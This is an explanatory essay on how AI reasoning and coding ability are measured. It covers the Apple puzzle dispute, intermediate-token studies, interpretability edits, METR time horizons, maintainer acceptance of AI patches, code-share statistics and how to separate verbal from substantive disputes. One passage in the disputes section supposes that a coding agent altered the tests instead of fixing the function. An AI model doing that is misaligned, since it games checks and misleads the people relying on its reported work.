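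The objection about impossible puzzles is stronger. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The first version of the Apple paper included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure, even if a model correctly said that the puzzle was impossible. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these puzzles, but add that most models already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which takes only 11 crossings.

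When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. That task requires no planning, because two pairs can row over and one pair can row back until everyone is across, which takes 197 trips. A more informative result is that the model also had little trouble with a boat for two, even at the size where the models Apple tested had mostly failed. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model.

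### Whether a program solves the puzzle

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure. The models wrote in the language Lua. In Python, such a program can be this short:

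```python
def solve(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        solve(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print("disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        solve(n - 1, spare, start, goal)

solve(15, "A", "B", "C")
```

The three lines after the "if" correspond to the three stages of the method: clear the smaller disks away, move the largest, and put the smaller ones back. When run, the program prints all 32,767 moves correctly.

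Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure how models work through a problem. Programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so a model can produce one without understanding it. The researchers compare the critics to a student who complains about having to solve integrals by hand in an exam when software can do it.

Suppose that a model writes this program correctly but makes an illegal move when it lists the moves for 10 disks itself. Whether it can solve the Tower of Hanoi depends on what counts as solving it:

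| What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|
| List every move without tools | Fails |
| Get every move printed, with any tools | Succeeds |
| Give a method that works for any number of disks | Succeeds |
| Apply a rule exactly at every step | Fails |
| Take logical steps toward a goal that is new to it (Mirzadeh and colleagues) | Fails if it learned the program from its training data |
| Turn a settled specification into instructions for a computer | Succeeds |

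The last row is the narrow sense of "programming", so a person could say that the model programmed a solution without reasoning its way to one. Apple's team and their critics mostly agree about what the models did with this puzzle, and to that extent their dispute is about what words mean.

They also disagree about what the failures predict. Shojaee and colleagues question whether a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could write complex code. This doubt was reasonable in June 2025, but agents now write much of companies' new software. One reason is that agents can run and correct their code, whereas the puzzle gave the models no feedback after a bad move.

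A system built around language models can also solve the puzzle itself reliably. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that completed more than a million steps, about as many as 20 disks require, without an error. According to the paper, a single model would almost surely fail somewhere if it had to get every step right. The system can do something that the model inside it can't, so anyone making a claim about "the AI" has to specify whether they mean the model or the system.

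*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a Communications of the ACM article sympathetic to Apple's paper, concedes that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but argues that people invented computers to get through such long and tedious problems. It is fair to expect that reliability from a machine a hospital might depend on, but a definition of reasoning that required it would exclude many people.

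### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Shojaee and colleagues also examined the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its intermediate tokens. On easy puzzles, it often found the correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and reached the correct one late.

But studies of this kind describe what the text contains, not how it affects the model's answers. Kambhampati and colleagues make the same complaint about a 2026 study that found shifting voices and perspectives in intermediate tokens. The study concluded that models generate "societies of thought" and implied that this is why they do well. To find out whether a feature of the text helps, researchers have to change it and see whether the answers change.

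*Beyond Semantics* (2025), by Kaya Stechly and colleagues, reports experiments that changed the text models learn from. The team trained models to find paths through mazes, using records of each step taken by a standard search algorithm, A\*, followed by the correct path. Because A\* has exact rules, software could check every step that a trained model wrote. Models trained only on correct records still sometimes wrote invalid steps before giving a correct path. The team then trained other models with each maze's record replaced by one from a different maze. These models found correct paths about as often, and in some cases did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

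A record from the wrong maze can't contain useful steps toward the answer, so these models must have benefited from the extra tokens in some other way, or needed them less than expected. The experiment shows that intermediate tokens can accompany good answers without making sense as an explanation, but not that this usually happens in large models. The team trained small models on a single kind of problem, whereas a commercial model learns to write intermediate tokens for thousands of kinds, and training rewards it when those tokens lead to correct answers.

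There is also good evidence that the tokens affect the answers of larger models. Golikov and colleagues cite other researchers' experiments in which errors inserted into a model's intermediate tokens threw it off course. In their own experiment, they had models solve several unrelated problems in a row and graded only the last. Every open model's accuracy fell as the text from the earlier problems built up. Attention is a measure of how much each earlier token influences the next one, and the models they examined gave between 10% and 16.5% of it to the earlier problems while working on the last.

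*State over Tokens* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. The paper treats intermediate tokens as the stored state of a calculation, and distinguishes this role from their meaning as English text. Suppose a model is working out 17 × 24 and writes 340 and 68, which add up to 408. Later steps depend on those numbers. If training had led the model to always write "blue" instead of 340, the calculation would work just as well, but a person reading it couldn't follow it. A model can also write a sensible sentence that no later step depends on.

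Researchers can test whether a model's intermediate tokens record how it reached its answer by giving it a hint, such as a note that the answer is probably C, and comparing its answers with and without the hint. If the hint changes the answer but doesn't appear in the intermediate tokens, those tokens are an incomplete record of what produced the answer.

### Editing the numbers inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model while it works. A neural network represents what it has read as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and it isn't obvious how vectors can keep track of order. If a network simply added up one vector for each symbol, it would represent 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 in the same way. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, investigate whether networks solve this problem by pairing each symbol with its position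 and adding up the pairs. The vector for a whole expression would then be

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a symbol, rᵢ is the vector for its position, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b resize, rotate and shift the result. In the simplest case, each number stands for itself, the first position is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). Then 4 − 7 becomes 4 · (1, 0) + 7 · (0, 1) = (4, 7), while 7 − 4 becomes (7, 4). Replacing the 4 in 4 − 7 with a 9 means subtracting 4 · (1, 0) and adding 9 · (1, 0), which gives (9, 7).

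The team tested this most thoroughly on GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They gave it six tasks: arithmetic, logical syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. For each task, they fitted the formula to the model's vectors, replaced the model's vectors for the question with the formula's, and let the model continue from there. Its accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points, so the formula had captured nearly everything about the question that the model needed.

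They also edited single parts of a question inside the model. For example, when the prompt contained −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the pair for the 3 and added one for an 8. This should change the model's answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In a sentence about economists who stopped some polite tourists, another edit made the model respond as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

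This is stronger evidence of how a model reaches its answers than anything the model writes about itself, because the team changed the process and saw the effect. The result is also hard to explain if the model just matches the whole question to a similar one in its training data, since the prompt still contained a 3 when the model answered as if it were an 8.

The experiment tests how the model represents a question, not how it works out the answer. To find an intermediate result, researchers would have to locate the product −12 inside the model, change it to, say, −20, and check that the answer became −22. McCoy and colleagues leave this for future work. They also had to decide in advance which positions to look for, which is easy for short expressions and much harder for a real codebase.

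About one edit in ten failed, and they think that networks only approximate symbolic structure. Another result supports this view. They trained a separate model to reconstruct complicated sentences from GPT-OSS's vector for the final period, and it succeeded 71% of the time with the real vectors but 96% of the time with the tidier ones from the formula. The structure was present but noisy, so it isn't exact enough to meet Lawrence and Maasch's definition.

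A model with this structure may still fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues describe a 2020 study of networks that translated sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may learn to represent the combinations it has seen in an orderly way without being able to extend this to others.

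### Predicting what code does

One of GPT-OSS's six tasks tests whether a model can work out what a program does. A typical question looks like this:

```python
def change(items):
    return ["K"] + items

def alter(items):
    return items[::-1]

x = ["A", "B", "C"]
y = ["D", "E"]

change(x)
```

The first function puts a K at the front of a list and the second reverses it, so the answer is K, A, B, C. The names "change" and "alter" don't help, because their definitions vary from question to question. The model has to connect each name with the right definition and each variable with the right list. GPT-OSS answered more than 96% of these questions correctly.

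The team's edits also worked here. Switching the function should make the model answer C, B, A, and switching the variable should make it answer K, D, E. The model gave the intended answer in 95 of 100 attempts at switching the function and 96 of 100 attempts at switching the variable. The model therefore seems to represent which function the program calls and which list the program uses as separate facts that it can recombine.

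A model that relied on names would be dangerous in ordinary programming. Suppose the date function were named "read_us_date" but read the day first. An agent that judged by the name would report the wrong date order, while one that worked through the code would notice the conflict. Ten-line programs are a very easy test of this, because real functions depend on others spread over many files.

A harder test would change the programming language itself to see whether a model can apply unfamiliar rules. The prompt could state that "[::-1]" now sorts a list instead of reversing it. A model that knew only the symbol's usual meaning would still reverse the list. In the closest mathematical test, "most" meant "least", and the models did fairly well. But those prompts changed only a few words, whereas a programmer learning a new language has to apply dozens of unfamiliar rules at once.

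All of these tests concern the narrow sense of "programming", since turning a specification into instructions requires knowing what the instructions do. They reveal little about the broad sense, because a model could predict the output of every function perfectly and still not ask how the company's customers write their dates. The questions with impossible premises come closer to testing the broad sense, because a model has to notice that something is wrong with the question. The stronger models did badly on them.

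### What the results rule out

Pure recall can't explain these results. A model that only looked up stored answers would get Ana's problem wrong once the numbers changed, but in 2024 GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell when they did. Such a model would also have no stored answer to a question that existed only as an edit to its own vectors.

The models tested also don't follow general rules perfectly. A model that did would read up and down columns as well as along rows, and would solve the Tower of Hanoi when given the algorithm. A model can still do well on difficult mathematics without this ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly all the competition problems in one layout and about two-thirds in the other. The models that showed these weaknesses were released between early 2025 and early 2026, so the results may not apply to the newest models.

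Most people who have read the evidence could agree that models learn procedures that work on new cases but carry them out imperfectly, and less reliably when a problem has an unfamiliar form. Whether to call this reasoning depends on whether reasoning has to be exact. A skeptic who thinks that models only interpolate between training examples should expect the weakness with unfamiliar forms to persist as models improve, while someone who sees it as noise should expect it to shrink. The small drops for GPT-5.4 on scrambled problems favor the prediction that it will shrink, but the much larger drop on questions with typing errors favors the prediction that it will persist.

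## How the definition of success changes the measured result

Whether the models could solve the Tower of Hanoi depended on what counted as solving it. Published figures about AI and code depend on similar choices, which headlines usually leave out. A test score is good evidence of an ability only if the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what its makers say it measures. In the date job, the tests were a valid measure of whether the function could handle two-digit years and stray spaces, but a poor measure of whether the company's records would contain the right dates.

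*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare language models. The reviewers separated each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning", the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A critic can accept that a model's answers match and still doubt that school problems are a fair sample of mathematical reasoning. The AIME has a similar weakness because its problems use numbers that students can manage without a calculator, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles larger ones.

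Of the benchmarks reviewed, 18.5% tested reasoning and 5.7% tested code generation. About 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53% came with evidence of their validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are rough because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately often, and whether a definition is contested is a matter of judgment.

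### Counting the code that AI writes

In an invented example, a company's coding agent writes 9,000 lines of code in a month and its programmers write 1,000. Reviewers then throw out or replace all but 3,000 of the agent's lines and 800 of the programmers'. The project also requires 20 design decisions, such as where to store the data and which date order to use, and the agent makes 3 of them.

| What the company counts | AI's part | AI's share |
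|---|---|---|
| Lines written | 9,000 of 10,000 | 90% |
| Lines that survive review | 3,000 of 3,800 | 79% |
| Design decisions | 3 of 20 | 15% |

The 90% helps estimate how much typing the agent saves, and the 79% shows how much of the code the company now maintains came from AI. The 15% is the relevant figure for deciding whether to dismiss the programmers, because it covers the part of the work that only the broad sense of "programming" includes. It is also the hardest of the three to measure. The date order counts as one decision out of 20 even though it might take up a single line, and another person could divide the same project into 50 decisions.

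The reviewers kept a third of the agent's lines and 80% of the programmers' lines. These shares don't measure the quality of the code, but the difference matters to a company that pays people to review it.

Technology companies have measured AI's share of their code in different ways. In June 2024, Google's engineers reported that AI was completing 50% of the characters in the company's code. They divided the number of characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the number they accepted or typed by hand, excluding pasted text. That October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. AI's share is unlikely to have halved in four months, so the two figures probably measure different things.

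Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, estimated in April 2025 that software had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories, which contain old code as well as new. If people wrote a project's first million lines and an agent writes the next 50,000, AI has written 100% of the new code but less than 5% of the total. Nadella's figure is therefore hard to compare with Pichai's, though news stories often put them side by side.

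In the best-known forecast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. If he meant all code written anywhere, the forecast for September 2025 was almost certainly wrong, because Google and Microsoft had reported shares of around 30% that spring. In October 2025, Amodei said that this forecast had come true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Both assessments can be right, because his covered only the code written at those companies.

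Amodei had also said in March that programmers would still have to specify an application's purpose and make the overall design decisions. People who quoted the 90% as a forecast that programmers would soon be unnecessary left this out. In the invented example's table, he was forecasting the first row and expected the last row to stay low for a while.

Even a count of lines of code depends on which lines it includes. In Boris Cherny's thirty days with Claude Code, the agent removed nearly as many lines as it added, so the code grew by only 2,000 lines. Counting both additions and removals would show how much code the agent changed, but that total would be a poor measure of how much new software Anthropic got.

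### Passing tests and being accepted

Open-source projects usually add a change only after a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, approves it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has twice compared this standard of approval with automated tests.

The first comparison, in 2025, used 18 tasks and one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's changes passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers thought that none of the passing changes were ready to merge as they stood. The tasks were large, with human-written versions of the same changes averaging more than 500 lines.

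For the second, METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair. Automated tests then check whether its solution fixes the problem (fail-to-pass) and whether features that already worked still do (pass-to-pass). Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote each one. Nearly all of the AI changes had passed the tests.

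The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much approval depends on who reviews a change and when. METR therefore reports acceptance as a percentage of the human rate. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%.

On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test score. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. By that standard, the unadjusted difference was 24 points. The acceptance rate therefore also depends on how it is measured, though all of these results are well below the test score.

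The adjustment adds uncertainty that METR's error bars don't include. The 68% is based on only 47 human changes, so its margin of error is about 13 points. The adjusted score of the model in the example would be 62% if the true rate were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%.

In its headline about the study, The Decoder reported that real developers would reject half of the AI-written code that passes the industry test. The headline fairly summarizes the main result, but it omits that the same developers rejected about a third of the human-written code and that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can revise and resubmit their changes after receiving comments. METR stresses that it isn't claiming the models were unable to satisfy maintainers, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

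Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Wordy or unconventional code is acceptable in a script that a scientist needs for one afternoon, but not in a project that people will maintain for ten years, for the reasons Naur gave. The test score is therefore the better guide for the scientist, provided the tests cover what the script has to do, and the acceptance rate is the better guide for the project. Neither measures how much time an agent saves when a programmer reviews its work and sends it back with comments. To measure that, METR suggests timing how long people and agents take to reach a finished change.

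Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI explains in its examination of coding benchmarks that developers of open-source projects write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. But when METR's maintainers reviewed a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems. In this benchmark, then, wrongly accepted solutions seem to distort the score more than wrongly rejected ones.

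### How reliable a system has to be

METR is better known for its time horizons, which express an AI's ability as a length of time. A time horizon of two hours at 50% means that METR expects the AI to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The two hours are the human's time, not how long the AI can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

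To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each AI then gets six runs at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 1/2.

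The required success rate has a large effect on the measured result. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) copies figures from METR's report on GPT-5, which give the model a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. These two values give b ≈ 0.81, and the formula then gives the lengths for other success rates.

| Required success rate | Length of task for GPT-5 | Source |
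|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR |
| 90% | About 9 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | Calculated from the curve |

All four rows describe the same model on the same tasks, and the calculated rows are only illustrations. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result. The shape of the curve is also a problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

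Measured time horizons were far longer by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues report that the best public models have a 50% time horizon of 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% time horizon were still about five and a half times shorter, as it was for GPT-5, it would now be around 5 hours. This is a reasonable guess because METR has found very similar growth at 50% and 80%, but the new tasks could have changed the ratio.

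The 50% figure is useful to someone who can easily recognize a failure and throw it away. If an hour of checking is enough to tell whether 27 hours' worth of work is right, a 50% chance of success is worth taking. The employee in the date job couldn't recognize the failure, so they needed a much higher success rate.

Running an agent again can improve on a 50% success rate, but for GPT-5 this worked on only some tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A success rate near 50% partly reflects which tasks a model can do, so companies would learn more from trying an agent on their own work than from the average.

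Estimates of how long people take are also uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Few of the tasks were that long, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. People who fail would usually have needed longer than those who succeed, so averaging only the successes makes a task look shorter than it is. The doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. The chart is therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how many hours of human work a model can replace.

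Many people who share the chart are interested in the second question. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes posts that imply AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR denies that an 8-hour time horizon means AI can do a professional's daily work. Its experts start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would, and someone who already knew the project might finish much faster. Most jobs also include work with other people and goals that software can't score.

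### Which tasks go into the average

OpenAI's researchers give agents real work every day, so its figures avoid some of these problems. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The October rate was 79% for watching for problems while a model trains and 25% for code that serves models to users.

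Udinmwen's TechRadar article, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), uses all three figures, and its headline contrasts the 79% with agents stumbling on "core software engineering". Depending on their view of AI, a writer could honestly report that agents succeed at nearly four-fifths of one kind of research task or that they fail at three-quarters of another.

The overall figure depends on how common each kind of task is. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that researchers handed over only these two kinds. An average of 46% would mean that about 39% of the tasks were monitoring and 61% were serving code:

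0.39 × 79% + 0.61 × 25% ≈ 46%

If the proportions were reversed, the same agents would succeed at 58% of their tasks. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, which would hold down the average success rate, so the rise from 23% to 46% could understate the improvement. The rise could also overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks agents tend to fail and now do those themselves.

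The 25% is therefore most relevant to a team that runs a model service, and the 79% to someone who needs training runs watched overnight. The 46% is most useful to OpenAI for planning how much of its current mix of work it can delegate.

OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 46% of tasks of two to four hours, although in METR's results from the same month, public models succeeded on half of the 27-hour tasks. The gap is more likely to come mainly from the tasks than from the models, since OpenAI's staff can presumably use models at least as good as the ones it sells. METR designs most of its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check, whereas research tasks inside a company depend on earlier decisions, conversations and a large private codebase. METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Engineers can expect results closer to METR's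 when they write a full specification with tests, and closer to OpenAI's when they type a short request into an unfamiliar system.

Models scored even lower on tasks that depend on judgment. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and according to Newsroom America, METR's employees found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what is worth testing is more like deciding what a program should do than like writing its code, so the 27-hour figure may not predict how well models do at "programming" in the broad sense.

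### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks measure how often a model is right on a single attempt, or whether it's right at least once in several. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) also measured whether models are right consistently. The Google team wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each group contains an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout.

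| Definition of success | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once within a group | 100% |
| Right consistently within a group | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The stricter definition of success separates models that otherwise look alike. All 12 models that Kelly and colleagues feature got at least one answer right in 98.5% or more of the groups, but the least consistent model got every answer right in only 18.6% of groups. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score.

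Much of the drop from about 97% to 86% could come from small error rates compounding, as in the chains of 20 requests. A model that gets 97% of questions right, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get four in a row right 0.97⁴ ≈ 88.5% of the time. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily reveal a weakness that the single-attempt score missed, but the lower number shows the same errors in a way that matters to someone who needs the model to be right repeatedly.

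Errors in real tasks usually cluster on particular tasks. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate, for example, how a beam bends under a load. In one harness, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 77.1% chance of succeeding in all three. If it were equally likely to succeed at every task, the first figure would imply a success rate of about 67% per attempt, since 1 − 0.33³ ≈ 0.965, and it would succeed in all three attempts only about 30% of the time (0.67³). The actual figure of 77% is much higher, so the model must have been dependable on most of the tasks and erratic on a few.

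This helps an engineer who can work out which tasks those are. The 96.5% figure applies if the engineer can recognize a correct result and discard the others, and the 77.1% figure applies if the code goes straight into use.

Consistency has at least two meanings, which *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates. A model can vary when it receives the same prompt again, and it can vary when someone changes a detail that shouldn't matter. The first kind of variation matters to a user who reruns one fixed instruction every night, and the second to a company whose customers all phrase their questions differently. Golikov and colleagues found the second kind when they changed the layout of competition problems.

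How Kelly and colleagues chose their questions also affects the scores. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers agreed that a failure would seem absurd. A model that scores 96% on such questions would presumably do better on a random sample of easy ones. The exam is a sensible way to look for weak spots, 73% of which involved pictures, but it doesn't measure how often a model fails at everyday requests.

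Evaluators also have to decide which answers count as failures. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that an awkward phrase, an unanswered request and seriously wrong advice shouldn't automatically count the same. It cites an earlier study in which models trained to follow instructions were right more often, but also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. Whether those models were more reliable depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If the agent in the date job had stopped to ask about the date order, it would have scored lower on a test that required a finished function, but the company would have been better off.

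### Programmers and software developers

In its job statistics, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts "computer programmers", who write, modify and test code, separately from "software developers", who design applications. This is close to the difference between the narrow and broad senses of "programming", although many people do both kinds of work.

In March 2025, the Washington Post reported that the number of computer programmers in the United States had fallen by 27.5% in two years. Other outlets added that the number was the lowest since 1980. Over the same two years, the number of software developers fell by only 0.3%.

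Developers greatly outnumber programmers. The bureau counted about 121,000 programmers in 2024 and about 1.9 million software developers, a figure that includes people who test software. With roughly 16 developers for every programmer, the two declines amount to

(1 × 27.5% + 16 × 0.3%) / 17 ≈ 1.9%

for both occupations together. A reader who took "programming jobs" to mean all jobs in which people create software would have overestimated the loss by a factor of about 14.

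The bureau projects that from 2024 to 2034 employment will fall 6% for programmers and rise 15% for developers and testers. Depending on which figure they quote, people can argue that AI will replace programmers or that it will create more work for them. Neither figure measures what AI has done. The bureau was already projecting a decline for computer programmers in 2015, years before language models could write useful code, partly because companies could hire programmers in countries with lower wages.

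Changes in job titles can also change employment counts. If employers renamed 20,000 of the 121,000 programmers "software developers" and gave them the same work, the number of programmers would fall by about 17% and the number of software developers would rise by about 1%, without anybody losing a job. This may be happening to some extent, since a company that leaves more of the coding to agents has a reason to choose job titles that reflect the rest of its staff's work.

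The combined figure or the one for developers is more relevant to a student deciding whether to study computer science, because most graduates who write software will have the title of developer. The figure for programmers is more relevant to someone who mainly turns other people's specifications into code. The company in the date job would need a different statistic to decide whether to keep an employee who asks customers how they write their dates, because neither occupation's total shows how much time its members spend on questions like that.

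## How to tell whether a disagreement about capability is about words

Two people can study the same employment figures and still disagree about whether AI is replacing programmers. They can test whether they disagree only about the word "programmers" by trying to continue the argument without it. Chalmers calls this the method of elimination. Nobody has to define the word, which helps because few people can define "programming" or "reasoning" on demand.

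### Barring the disputed word

The method has three steps:

1. Bar the word that may be causing the trouble, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute is at least partly substantive, and the parties can argue about that sentence instead. If there isn't, the dispute is verbal, with a few exceptions.

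Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, discusses a simple case. Fozzy, an American, says that more than seven billion people live on earth. Guido, whose first language is German, says there are far fewer. The German word "Billion" means 10¹², and Guido assumes the English word does too. If they stop using the word "billion" and write out 7,000,000,000 instead, they have nothing left to argue about.

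For harder cases, Chalmers offers a rough test of whether a new sentence is part of the old dispute. It passes if the parties would agree about the original sentence once they agreed on whether the new one was true or false. In the date job, the auditor suspected that the agent had altered the tests and left the function alone, so "The agent changed the function" passes. If both accept it, the auditor drops the objection, and if both reject it, the manager drops the claim that the agent programmed. The engineer, who had read the whole record, can't offer a sentence that passes.

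Sentences that matter only because they settle what the word means don't count. Suppose two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet would both accept the ruling of the president of the astronomical society, but disagree about who the president is. Learning who it is would end their argument, but only by telling them how to use "planet".

The new sentence may contain another disputed word. If the engineer said the agent hadn't "understood" the request, the parties would have to bar "understood" as well and try again.

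### Subscripts and taboo words

When each party can define the disputed word, Chalmers suggests replacing it with two new words, one for each definition. In an argument about free will, for example, freedom₁ might be the ability to do what one wants, and freedom₂ the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. The parties then look for a disagreement about freedom₁ or freedom₂, such as whether people need freedom₂ to be morally responsible.

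For the date job, programming₁ could be the narrow sense of "programming" and programming₂ the broad sense, which includes working out what the program should do. The manager and the engineer can agree that the agent did programming₁ but not all of programming₂. If they still disagree, it will be about a more substantive claim, such as "agents will be doing programming₂ within two years".

According to Chalmers, if people agree on everything else about the two but still disagree about which is *really* programming, they can only be asking how a community uses the word, or how it should use it. A survey of programmers could answer the first question without anyone looking at an agent.

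The AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recommended a similar technique in a 2008 essay, *Taboo Your Words*. The name comes from a party game in which players get a partner to guess a word without saying it or several related words. Yudkowsky imagines two people arguing about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. If they can't use the word "sound", one says that the tree makes the air vibrate, the other says that nobody hears it, and both are right.

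Yudkowsky advises against inventing a replacement word and prefers describing what people can observe and how it works. This is sensible, because "programming₂" can become as vague as "programming" once people forget its definition. But subscripts are shorter than descriptions, so they are convenient for checking an argument with several steps.

### When the words run out

Chalmers doesn't regard the method as mechanical, and he describes a case in which it fails. If "tall" were the only descriptive word in a language, speakers who barred it couldn't express a disagreement about a person's height, even if they had one. English has enough words to avoid this problem, except with a few very basic concepts. Two people might agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behavior but disagree about whether the mouse is conscious. If they bar "conscious", they can only ask whether the mouse has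 experiences, which is the same question. Chalmers calls this a bedrock dispute. He thinks some disputes about what people morally ought to do are bedrock disputes too.

Some arguments about AI lead to a disagreement that the parties can't break down any further. Suppose someone denies that an agent understands a date function because the agent has no experiences. The parties can stop using the word "understands", but then they disagree about "experiences" and can't put that disagreement in simpler terms. They have still learned that no coding test would settle their dispute.

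Cohnitz thinks that Chalmers's method can count a verbal dispute as substantive. He uses Chalmers's own example of humans and Martians looking at a table with two apples on it. The humans count two objects, but the Martians count three because they treat any collection of things as a further object. Chalmers suggests that they could settle this by agreeing that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". Cohnitz replies that the humans might still insist that the third object doesn't really exist, because each side has its own basic concept of existence and may be unable to acquire the other's. Chalmers's method would then count their dispute as substantive, although Cohnitz thinks they are still talking past each other.

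Cohnitz calls this a deep conceptual disagreement. In a shallow one, both parties can grasp both meanings and would stop disagreeing once someone distinguished them. If he is right, a dispute that survives elimination and contains only very basic words may not be about the facts. This is a reason for caution in arguments about consciousness, but it matters much less for code, because engineers who use "defect" differently can explain to each other what they mean.

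### Who said that coding is solved

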